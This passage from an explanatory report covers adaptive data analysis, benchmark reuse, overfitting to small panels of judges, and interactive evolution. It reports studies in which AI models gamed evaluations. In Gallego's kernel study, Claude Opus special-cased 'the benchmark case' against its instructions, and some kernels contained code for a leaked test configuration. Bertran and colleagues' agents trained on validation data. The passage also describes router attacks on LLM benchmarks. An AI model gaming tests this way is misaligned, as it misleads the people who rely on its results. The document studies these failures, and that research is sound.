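4. In the first run, its expected value for x can therefore be at most e^ε times as large. The same is true of everyone in the sample, so the sample average exceeds the population average by at most about ε in expectation.

Dwork and colleagues needed a stronger result to cover many questions, so they proved that the two averages are close with high probability.

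In a sample of n people, one person can change an average by at most 1/n, so a little noise hides that person's influence on one answer. Over k answers, the loss of privacy grows only as √k, so keeping the total loss to ε takes noise of about √k/(nε) per answer. The total error is roughly ε + √k/(nε). The best choice of ε reduces it to about k^(1/4)/√n, the rate that Feldman and colleagues report for noisy answers. The error stays small until k approaches n². Constants aside, a sample of 1,000 can support about a million adaptive questions with noise, compared with about a thousand without it.

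Dwork and colleagues also found a method that answers exponentially many adaptive questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in each record. For k questions that come in r rounds, they gave a fast method that needs a sample size proportional to r × log k.

In general, efficient methods can't accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than n³. In their proof, an analyst reconstructs the hidden sample using fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated copies. The analyst uses the codes to design about n² questions whose accurate answers reveal one member of the sample, then leaves that member out and repeats the process. After nearly n repetitions, the analyst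 knows almost the whole sample and can easily find a question that the holder will get wrong. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, designed a code that reveals the sample with only about n² questions in total. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the number of questions that can be answered accurately by adding noise.

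Both results assume, as most cryptographers accept, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Both also require records with enough attributes that the number of possible records grows faster than any fixed power of n. With still more attributes (about n² in Steinke and Ullman's version), the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power. The analyst in these proofs knows the population in advance and designs every question to expose the sample, which few real analysts do.

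The noise has to be unpredictable to the analyst. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic answering rule into an error above 0.1 within about n log n questions. In the simplest case, the analyst simulates the rule on every sample that fits the answers so far, then picks a question that will rule out a large share of those samples whatever the answer. If the analyst has realistic computing power, then under a standard cryptographic assumption a deterministic rule can still answer about n² questions accurately by generating pseudorandom noise from the sample.

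The theory is less settled when answers must be very precise. To answer k questions within a tolerance of e, the noise method needs a sample of about √k/e². *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) describes whether about √k/e + 1/e² would be enough as an open question. For 10,000 questions and a tolerance of 0.05, the first formula gives 40,000 observations and the second gives 2,400, ignoring constants and logarithms.

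### More criteria, more winners

Developers often see more than one score per candidate, such as separate results for each task. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied how this affects reuse. In their model, a benchmark measures every submission on d criteria, each from 0 to 1 with lower values better. In each round a developer submits a model and a user chooses how to weight the criteria. The benchmark reports only an estimate of the best true weighted score among all models so far. For a fixed accuracy, the test set that k submissions require grows as

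- log k, if the number of criteria is fixed
- √k, once the number of criteria exceeds some constant times log k

The second rate applies to arbitrary adaptive questions, since a limit of n² questions means that n must grow as √k. Between the two regimes, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

With a single weighting of the criteria, new records are rare, because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by 0.01 at most a hundred times. A leaderboard that reports only clear improvements therefore reveals little about its test set, and Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, relies on this. With several weightings, many more models can set a record under at least one of them. For example, if lower scores are better, three models could score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. The second beats the first by 0.1 if the criteria count equally, and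 the third beats both by at least 0.3 if only the second criterion counts. Allouah and Duchi call the length of the longest possible chain of such records the frontier capacity, and prove that the required test set grows at least as fast as its square root, up to the √k limit.

Reporting only which model is approximately the best doesn't remove the √k factor when there are many criteria. A developer can submit two models that differ only in that one's score depends on an unknown average and the other's on a threshold the developer chose. Learning which model won tells the developer whether the average is above or below the threshold, and a few more pairs narrow it down. Limiting how users can weight the criteria helps more. If they can ask about only one criterion at a time, the factor reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

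Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They took two models with complementary errors and built thousands of routers that randomly assigned each question to one of the two. They then combined the routers that looked good into a final router by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's task scores whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final router came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with the overall score and 95.2% with task scores, but it never came first on held-out questions. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

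### If the judges are the sample

These theorems all concern data, so applying them to judges is an inference. If the judges are treated as a sample from the target population of evaluators, evaluating a candidate means estimating the average score that population would give it. On this reading, n is the number of judges, regardless of how many prompts they score.

For one candidate that the team fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of

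√(ln(2/0.05) ÷ (2n))

On a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed margin of error is about 0.02 for 5,000 judges and 0.61 for five. If five judges give an average of 0.5, the true score could therefore be anywhere on the scale, even before the panel is reused.

A very small panel can misrepresent the target population even when its judges compare candidates instead of scoring them. If that population is evenly split between two rubrics, three randomly chosen judges will all use the same rubric one time in four, and five judges one time in sixteen.

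The same tools give a number of judges large enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, a margin of 0.1 for every rubric in the chatbot search. The rows for reused judges apply the argument about bits to the number of histories the search could have followed.

| How the search uses its judges | Judges sufficient |
|---|---|
| One rubric, fixed in advance | 185 |
| 240 rubrics, all fixed in advance | 459 |
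| 30 rounds of 8, same judges, search learns only each round's winner | about 3,300 |
| 30 rounds of 8, same judges, search sees every average to two decimals | about 54,000 |
| 30 rounds of 8, new judges each round | about 13,800 in total |

These numbers are sufficient, but smaller panels may do well in practice. They show that the information the search gets from its judges matters as much as how often it consults them. Written comments would give it even more information.

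Adding noise can't make up for having very few judges. Hiding one judge's influence over 240 answers takes noise of about √240/n, where n is the number of judges. That is 0.003 for 5,000 judges, which nobody would notice, but about 3 for five judges, which is three times the length of the scale.

Treating judges like data points fails in two main ways. First, the theorems assume independent draws from the population, but teams usually use colleagues, contractors or whichever language models they can access. Judges also tend to share errors, and *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that much less is known about adaptive analysis when observations are correlated.

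Worst-case bounds also don't predict typical losses. Hoeffding's inequality allows for cases where some judges give a candidate 0 and others give it 1. If a team knew that judges' scores for a candidate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin for five randomly chosen judges would be about 0.13. The worst case for adaptive questions requires candidates that appeal strongly to the judges in the pool and to nobody else, which a search may be unable to produce.

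As a milder example, suppose a chatbot's answers can vary in 1,000 small ways that don't affect quality, and each judge likes or dislikes each variation at random. The majority-vote attack works on one judge just as it did on the leaderboard, with the judge's tastes as the hidden labels. With scores for 100 random candidates, the search can build one that matches about 60% of this judge's tastes and 50% of anyone else's. Against the average score of three judges, the same attack reaches only about 56%, and against twelve about 53%, because averaging divides the inflation by the square root of the number of judges. The worst-case formula would allow an error as large as the whole scale for any of these panels.

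## Why have reused benchmarks held up better than the theory suggests?

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Since 2012, researchers have mostly scored their image classifiers on the same 50,000 of these photographs. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) puts the number of papers that use ImageNet in the tens of thousands, and most teams try many more models than they publish. In the worst case, plain averages on 50,000 images become useless after roughly 50,000 adaptive questions, and Arora and Zhang think researchers have already passed that number. If ordinary research resembled the worst case, ImageNet scores would have lost most of their meaning years ago.

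### New photographs, nearly the same ranking

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether models had overfit to reused test sets. They built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten categories. They took new images from the original sources, chose photographs uploaded in a similar period, and copied the original labelling instructions. They then ran models published over about a decade on the new sets.

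The models all did worse. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well from the old ones:

- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

Overfitting should produce slopes below 1, but these are above 1. The most recent models followed the longest series of experiments on the old images, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy on new ones. On CIFAR-10, however, the best model lost 2.9 points, while an older method that ranked 31st lost 12.5.

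Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. Chance could account for only about a point of the drop on ImageNet. They assembled two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing them by how often crowd workers agreed that a photograph showed its category. In the first new set, workers agreed 73% of the time on average, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. In the other two, accuracy was 3.2 points lower at 85% agreement and 2.1 points higher at 93%. The level of agreement, a detail of the labelling procedure, therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points.

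They could have missed overfitting that caused every model to lose the same number of points, because a uniform loss would not change the slope. Ruling that out requires a second test set from the same random draw as the first.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, has many such pairs. It splits each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see as they go, and a private part that decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 competitions. The four largest competitions scored by accuracy each received between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions, and public and private accuracy nearly matched. Among the top tenth of submissions by public score, the two differed by at most about a percentage point.

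In a more sensitive test, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than a random split should produce in most of these four competitions. The departure from chance was largest for the top submissions and smallest for each team's first submission, which is what mild overfitting would look like. But the test assumes that submissions are unrelated, and many contestants use the same software, so some of the pattern may have another cause.

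Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had much larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these to very small test sets or to splits that weren't properly random, and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. One of the five comes closer than any of the other competitions to having a small pool of judges, because its test examples, about 4,000 in all, were brain recordings from the same seven people.

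### What ordinary research does differently

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse has done so little damage, and more than one could be right.

Reused benchmarks may have held up because the models tested on them are so similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models make nearly the same errors, a test set that happens to overrate one also overrates the other, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading result. Under the standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to score about 257,000 models to within a percentage point, provided researchers choose the models in advance. Allowing for similarity roughly quadruples that number. It rises to about 100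 million if we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest, but Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify. The benefit is also less certain when researchers choose models based on earlier test results, because it then depends on all the models they might have tried, including those that nobody built.

ImageNet's 1,000 categories may help too. The coin-flip attack relies on reversing bad guesses, which doesn't work with 1,000 possible labels because a wrong guess rules out only one of them. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of questions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories, provided the questions are few compared with the test examples. They also attacked ImageNet, starting from a good classifier and guessing only among its most likely labels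 for each image. After 5,000 questions, they had inflated the score by about 3 points. The majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points on 50,000 coin-flip labels with the same number of questions.

This can't be the whole explanation, because forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure designed for two-category problems, and they also showed little sign of overfitting.

Another proposal is that researchers may not use earlier answers as effectively as the worst case requires. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) set mathematical limits on how strongly an analyst responds to past results, and derived guarantees that range from those for fixed questions to those for fully adaptive ones. For example, an analyst who gives little weight to old results can't carry out the majority-vote attack, which needs the scores of all 100 lists at the end. Gradient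 descent, the standard method of training neural networks, also satisfies their conditions in some settings. Arora and Zhang call the idea that researchers have short memories interesting but ultimately untestable, and complain that it doesn't show how to avoid or detect overfitting.

One explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the test set could rebuild a model from a description of k bits. The bit-counting argument for adaptive questions then applies to the description, so the error in the model's score on N test examples is at most a small constant times √(k/N). Only the final description counts toward k, however many experiments led to it. The description can leave out a network's millions of parameters, because the reader can train a new network from the recipe.

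The reader has to be an expert, or the description would need to explain calculus. But the expert must also know nothing discovered since the test set was created, because a technique may have become popular by doing well on it. Arora and Zhang imagine a researcher who fell asleep on the day the test set was made. This researcher would understand "train with momentum 0.9", but "use batch normalization" would need explaining because nobody had invented it yet.

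They wrote such a description for ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet classifier, in between 426 and 1,032 bits. The length depends on how English text is counted and on whether the sleeper already knows the recipe for AlexNet, an earlier model that may predate the test set. ResNet-152 had a measured error of 4.49%, counting an image as correct if any of the model's five guesses was right. The bound puts its true error at no more than 7.39% with the shortest description and 9.49% with the longest. Even the lower limit leaves room for a fair amount of overfitting, but both rule out a collapse in accuracy.

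### Handing over a strategy in 32 tokens

Nobody can put an expert to sleep in 2012 and wake them for a test. But a fresh copy of a language model knows nothing about an earlier copy's experiments unless someone passes it on. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test the idea, with Claude Opus in every role:

1. An explorer receives training data and starter code. It changes the code, trains a model and sees the model's score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. It never sees the validation examples.
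2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a compressor reads its notes and code and writes down the strategy in at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and again in at most 32.
3. A fresh reproducer receives only this prompt, the training data and starter code. It trains a model, and the researchers score it.

The eight tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying images, modelling text and predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. For CIFAR-10, the reproducer's only information about the explorer's work was one prompt that gave the type of network, the layer sizes and a few training settings.

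With either prompt length, the reproducers beat the explorer's score or came within 5% of it on 38 of the 41 records the explorers set. Two of the three misses were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues tried a blank prompt on six tasks, and the reproducer only got about as far as the explorer's first record, so the prompts did carry the information. They also compressed one text-modelling strategy with about thirty unusual choices even further. A 16-token prompt still worked, but an 8-token prompt did not, because it lost the batch size and other settings.

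The explorers hadn't overfitted. Their scores on a separate holdout set closely followed their validation scores on all eight tasks, and explorers that were told only whether each model had set a record did about as well.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token prompt gives a margin of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens, including gibberish, as equally likely. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, so close agreement is evidence about the explorer's strategy rather than proof.

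Claude also learned about image classification from a literature that had used the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years. The validation and holdout sets for the image tasks were two halves of the same standard pool, so any advantage the field had built up on that pool would probably raise both scores. This is much less of a worry for the one task of the eight that used synthetic gene data, and the reproducers matched all four of its records.

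Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers that their only objective was to maximise the validation score and let them read the validation examples. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

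These gains disappeared under compression, even with prompts of 128 tokens. The explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's at all 38 overfitted records and at 6 of the 64 others, so a gap of this size detected overfitting with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

That result is impressive, but the cheating was blatant. A reproducer without the validation examples could hardly have matched a model trained on them. The experiment provides less evidence about gradual overfitting through scores alone, because none occurred in the ordinary runs for the test to detect.

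### Thirty per cent of wins that didn't transfer

A similar search went worse when each score came from far fewer test cases. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model rewrote the current best kernel, and the new version replaced it if it scored higher on a few configurations (problem sizes or sets of parameters), typically three. The model saw the speed and correctness on each configuration and was told that the kernel had to work generally. After the search, Gallego ran the winner once on a configuration that had not been used in the search.

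The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the originals on the measured configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) did not keep that gain on the unseen configuration.

| Why the gain didn't transfer | Wins | Example | Speed on measured configurations | Speed on the unseen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured configurations | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
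| Wrong answers in code the search never ran | 2 | Cryptographic lookup, Gemini | 36.5× | Incorrect |
| Strategy suited only to the measured sizes or data | 3 | Sorting numbers into buckets, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign: no room for improvement | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus | 1.26× | 1.00× |

*Speeds are relative to the original kernel.*

The clearest case is a cryptographic task in which every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus wrote a fast route for degree 2, explaining that this was "the benchmark case", and left a slow general route for other degrees. The instructions had forbidden fixing such values in the code. Opus complied in a sense, because its kernel read the degree at run time and then checked whether it was 2. The kernel became 8.14 times as fast on the measured configurations but ran at 0.90 times the original speed on degree 3.

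Another kernel by Opus contained no such check, so a reader looking for suspicious branches would have found none. It sped up a multiplication routine by giving each thread some small tables. The measured configurations used the routine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The unseen configuration used it fifteen times, which exhausted the processor's fast storage and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original. The unseen configuration never appears in the model's recorded reasoning over ten rounds.

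In the two benign cases, the kernels were fine. The wave simulation ran faster on a small grid, but on the larger unseen grid the original already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, which left little room for improvement. Without these two cases, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed.

The count also misses some gaming. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the unseen configuration, and four winning kernels contained special code for it. Gallego counted these as successful transfers, then reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. On one, GPT-5.5's kernel ran the unseen configuration at 2.31 times the original speed when the description revealed it and at 0.68 times when it didn't.

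The 30% figure is rough. Even if the 53 wins were independent, which they aren't, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego used one type of chip and one run per model and task, and an AI grader assigned the causes. A second AI grader chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases. The unseen configurations were also deliberately different from the measured ones, so some of the loss is more like the drop caused by the harder photographs in the new ImageNet test set than like overfitting to a sample. But the instructions were to write kernels that work generally, and these kernels didn't.

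Gallego calculates that guaranteeing scores accurate to within a tenth of the scale over ten rounds would take about 530 randomly drawn configurations, even if the model had learned only whether each new kernel won. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples per task in their ordinary runs. They also hid those examples from the explorer, while Gallego's kernels could read which configuration they were running on. Because the two studies differ in both ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

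### When a small loss is most of the gain

Even a gap of less than a point on Kaggle may be as large as the improvement that a search was meant to find. Suppose tuning raises a model's true accuracy from 80.0% to 81.0%, and the search then moves on to a version with a better validation score but a true accuracy of 80.5%. The team has lost half of what the search had gained, even though half a point is a small difference on a leaderboard.

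Schneider and colleagues measure overtuning in this relative way, which helps to explain why they find a bigger problem than the benchmark studies do. Besides the roughly 10% of searches that lost everything they had gained, about another 20% lost at least a tenth of their best improvement. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches that never improved by more than 0.001 on the test measure, because a ratio would be unstable for them. The rates also varied widely between collections of experiments. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and over 15% lost everything they had gained.

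These searches all tried random settings or went through a fixed grid, then kept whatever scored best. None used earlier scores to choose what to try next, so the losses came from selection alone.

Selection can distort a public ranking in the same way. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would overstate its variant's quality by about 20 points on average. New votes would correct that error, but not any advantage the variant had gained by suiting the tastes of Chatbot Arena's voters, because the new votes would come from the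 same group of people.

### From test images to judges

The reassuring results come from tests with thousands of examples, usually labeled by many people. For the new ImageNet set, at least ten crowd workers looked at each candidate photograph, so a classifier could gain little by matching any one worker's judgment. But if three judges score every candidate in a search, each judge's taste accounts for a third of every score.

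Short descriptions give much less protection when there are only a few evaluators. "End every answer with a numbered plan" has fewer than 40 characters, or roughly 40 bits by Arora and Zhang's lower estimate for English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the description-length argument guarantees a margin of about 0.06 for a 40-bit strategy tested on 5,000 independent examples. With three judges, the margin is 2.3, more than twice the whole scale.

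The compress-and-reproduce test could miss this kind of overfitting. An agent can't pass on 200 memorised images in 32 tokens, but it can easily pass on an instruction to use the numbered plans that a judge prefers. A fresh agent would follow it, and the same three judges would rate the result just as highly. To expose the problem, the team would need fresh judges as well as a fresh agent.

Search can also fit a judge's preferences more directly than it can fit test images. An ImageNet researcher changes the network or its training settings, and the classifier then learns from other photographs, so it is difficult to raise the score on one particular test image. A language model that rewrites prompts can use a judge's comments to write the judge's preferences into the next version. This is closer to Gallego's setting, where the model was given its kernel's speed on each configuration. In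 an objective search, the judge's preferences can still enter through the rubric.

The other explanations apply only partly here. Having many categories offers no protection when a judge just picks the better of two answers. A researcher's short memory may limit overfitting, but an automated loop can log every past score. Similarity between candidates should help within a round, because eight variations on one rubric are less likely to include a lucky high scorer than eight unrelated rubrics are. But it doesn't stop the influence of a judge's taste from building up over thirty rounds.

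## What has evolution guided by human choices shown?

Loops with a single human judge are much older than language models. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that draws branching, insect-like figures called biomorphs. A few numbers act as genes and set the number and angles of a figure's branches. The user picks a figure from the screen, the program fills the next screen with slightly altered copies of it, and the user picks again.

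Engineers and artists turned this into a general method called interactive evolutionary computation, in which a person's judgment replaces the formula that would normally score candidates. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers that applied it to everything from jazz melodies to coffee blends. A session usually goes like this:

1. The program creates a screenful of random candidates and stores each one as a string of numbers.
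2. The user picks favourites or rates every candidate.
3. The program mixes numbers from pairs of favourites (recombination) and changes some of them at random (mutation).
4. The offspring fill the next screen, and the user judges again until satisfied or tired.

### Why there is usually only one judge

People tire quickly, and Takagi puts the practical limit at 10 or 20 rounds. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) gives 10 to 20 as the usual number of candidates per round. A session therefore covers at most about 400 candidates, while an automatic search can try hundreds of thousands.

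Sounds are especially tiring to judge because a listener has to hear them one at a time and remember them. In *Recovering System of the Distorted Speech using Interactive Genetic Algorithms* (Watanabe and Takagi, 1995), three people each evolved a filter to make distorted speech clearer. Each person rated 20 filters a round for 40 rounds, which took five days at 1.5 to 2.5 hours a day. Having several people rate every filter would have multiplied that work, which is probably why most of these systems have only one judge.

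Ratings are also coarse. Takagi points out that nobody can reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a 100-point scale, and found that a scale with only a few levels is less tiring to use. In simulations, the coarser scale slowed the search noticeably only after several tens or hundreds of rounds, and few users continue that long.

Coarse answers limit how much information a search can get about its judge. Picking one favourite out of 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits, or 86 bits over 20 rounds. Rating all 20 on a five-level scale conveys up to 46 bits a round, or 929 in total. By the bit-counting argument for adaptive questions, a session with single picks has far fewer ways to fit one person's peculiarities, though that person's taste may still differ from everyone else's.

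*Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008) found that users' preferences also changed easily as they interacted with the system. Takagi notes that people rate candidates relative to the others in the same round, so a 4 in round two and a 4 in round fifteen may mean different things.

Random slips act as noise, and Takagi cites simulations in which fluctuations of the size measured in real users hardly affected the search. A lasting change of taste matters more. It stops any one quirk from building up over the whole session, but the final result may suit only the user's taste in the last few rounds.

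### What the cures for fatigue do to overfitting

To save the user effort, many systems train a model to predict the ratings. In one design that Takagi describes, the model scores 200 candidates by their distance from those the user has already rated, and the user sees only the best ten. Choosing candidates by their predicted ratings brings back the optimizer's curse. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the user's real ratings, the ten best predictions will average about two standard deviations above the mean, but the user's ratings of those candidates will average only about one.

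The user can correct this error by rating the ten candidates, but some systems stop collecting ratings. In one robot project, the user shone a light on a robot's sensors whenever it behaved badly, and the search then continued with a model of the user's preferences. Nobody corrects the model at that stage, so its errors can build up from round to round.

Takagi's survey reports models that predicted users' ratings poorly, rather than searches that exploited such models. For example, a display that sorted candidates by predicted rating did well in simulation but didn't significantly reduce real users' fatigue. Part of the problem is that users' standards shift, which makes their old ratings misleading as training data. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) note in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* that a model updated after every choice can overfit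 or underfit the user's latest preferences. Their system for designing floor plans uses no such model. It shows four plans from a small region of the possible designs, then centres the region on the plan the user picks. They tested it only on simulated users.

Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, propose replacing ratings with eye movements, assuming that people look more at better candidates. People also stare at strange things, so this search might produce conspicuous images instead of good ones. In the only test, users did the simple task of finding bright colours while moving a mouse to wherever they were looking.

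An automatic critic can replace the user. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, Machado, Romero and Manaris (2008) trained a neural network to tell famous paintings from images that their program had evolved. They then evolved images that the network classified as paintings, added these to its training set as non-paintings, retrained it and ran the evolution again. Retraining would make the network less likely to misclassify similar images, which pushed the program towards new kinds of images.

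But the labels recorded only where an image came from, not whether anyone liked it. Even if the program had evolved an excellent image, the next critic would have been trained to reject it. Developers who retrain reward models usually avoid this problem by collecting new human judgments.

Another way to save effort is to exclude bad candidates in advance. In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on pictures of faces, shoes and chairs, so that the networks turn most lists of 20 numbers into plausible images. The user picks from 20 images, and the program mixes and mutates the lists that produced the chosen ones.

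Sixteen volunteers used this system to recreate a particular shoe and a particular face, with at least ten rounds for each. Afterwards, they chose the best image from a shuffled set of everything they had selected. For faces, the best image came 79% of the way through the session on average, which suggests the search was still making progress. For shoes, the figure was 56%, because many volunteers had found their shoe within a few rounds and had to keep going. Nobody else rated the images, so the study can't show whether others would have seen the progress.

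Shrinking the design space helps protect against one judge's taste if it mainly removes features that can please a judge without adding quality. Removing features at random doesn't give this protection in the linear model, because it shrinks the true weights and the judge's deviations in the same proportion. The winner therefore reaches the same share of the quality still attainable.

A search can also drift out of the space its designers intended. In Bontrager and colleagues' system, repeated mixing and mutation produced lists of numbers unlike those used to train the image generator. The researchers think this is why the images showed more flaws the longer they evolved.

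### Novelty, strangers and crowds

In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013), six users evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to get through a maze full of dead ends. Most of the exploring was left to novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The users picked promising paths from a screen of 12, then asked for small variations, novel descendants or direct optimisation towards the goal.

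Over 30 runs on the harder maze, users needed 32 choices and 7,481 trials of the robot on average. Novelty search alone needed 33,320 trials, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in only 4 of 30 runs. Users could see the maze, which gave them an advantage. But an automatic search that rewarded each step along the correct path still needed 26,954 trials.

Novelty search can't exploit the user's taste because it doesn't measure that taste. In these runs, the program tried about 230 candidates for every choice the user made, so the user had much less influence per candidate than in an ordinary session. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal, whatever the user thought of its path, so the user's quirks could slow the search but couldn't make a failure count as a success.

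The website Picbreeder reduces fatigue by letting many people build on one another's work. A user evolves pictures by choosing from 15 at a time, then publishes a favourite, and anyone can continue evolving it. Users evolved a picture of a skull this way in 74 generations. When Woolley and Stanley made the skull the target of an automatic search with the same algorithm, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

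Their explanation is that the skull's ancestors didn't look like skulls, so a search for resemblance discarded them. Changing tastes helped here, because users kept pictures that were interesting for other reasons. This suggests that a fixed standard can make a search miss good candidates even when the standard describes the goal perfectly, which is a different problem from overfitting.

Picbreeder also provides a weak check on individual taste, since strangers continue a picture only if they like it too. But people choose which pictures to continue, so each picture attracts users who already share its creator's taste.

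MacCallum and colleagues used a crowd to evolve music in a project called DarwinTunes. The program kept 100 short loops of sound, which listeners rated from one to five. Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the ten best became parents and the program deleted the ten worst. Inside Science reports that 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations. That is about 12 ratings per listener, so a typical listener could not have steered the search far. Each loop received fewer than two ratings on average, which made its score noisy.

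The music's measured appeal rose early and then quickly levelled off, according to the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre. The centre's account suggests that recombination was probably breaking up combinations of rhythm and chords that people liked, so the levelling off isn't clear evidence that the program had overfitted to its listeners.

### When the result was meant for other people

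Many of these systems, like the politician's speechwriting assistant, are meant to fit one person's taste. Takagi's survey describes hearing aids that wearers tune by rating the sound, because nobody else can perceive what they hear.

Interactive evolution provides evidence about overfitting to a judge only if the result was meant for other people and they evaluated it. Takagi urged researchers to run more statistical tests with human subjects, but few studies have shown evolved results to outsiders, and those that have are small.

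Watanabe and Takagi's study of speech filters comes closest to a direct test. They asked 32 listeners to rate three users' filters from rounds 10, 20 and 40. All nine filters improved the distorted speech, so the improvements the users had selected for carried over to other people. The listeners liked the round 40 filter best for two of the users, but for the third they preferred the round 10 filter to both later ones.

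Overfitting would produce this rise and fall, but the third user may instead have become careless or lost a good filter by chance. A blind comparison of his own filters could have separated these explanations. If he preferred the last filter and the listeners preferred the first, the search had probably fitted his taste. If he also preferred the first, the search had just produced a worse filter. The experiment also used only one recording, 2.5 seconds of a man saying "thank you very much" in Japanese, so the filters may have suited that recording better than speech in general.

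Aoki and Takagi (1997), in *3-D CG Lighting with an Interactive GA*, compared evolved designs with handmade ones. Five amateurs lit a computer-generated figure of a woman to convey four moods or roles, such as a film villain. They designed the lighting for each once by hand and once by rating nine images a round, and 20 other people compared the results. In eight of the 20 pairs of designs, the handmade lighting scored poorly, and the evolved version was significantly better every time. In the other twelve, the evolved version was mostly no better and sometimes worse.

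Aoki and Takagi suggest that the better designers already had a good arrangement in mind and could set it up directly. Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean, since a design that scored badly through bad luck is usually followed by a better one. The outsiders saw only finished designs, so the study can't show whether the later rounds of evolution helped or hurt.

Police composites are an important practical case because a picture of a suspect is useful only if other people recognise it. *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging* lists two systems, EvoFIT and EFIT-V, that evolve faces from a witness's choices. In *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?*, participants went through two cycles of selection with EvoFIT, then adjusted features such as skin tone and added hair. *Applied screening tests for the detection of superior face recognition*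 cites an experiment in which other people correctly named 45% of EvoFIT faces.

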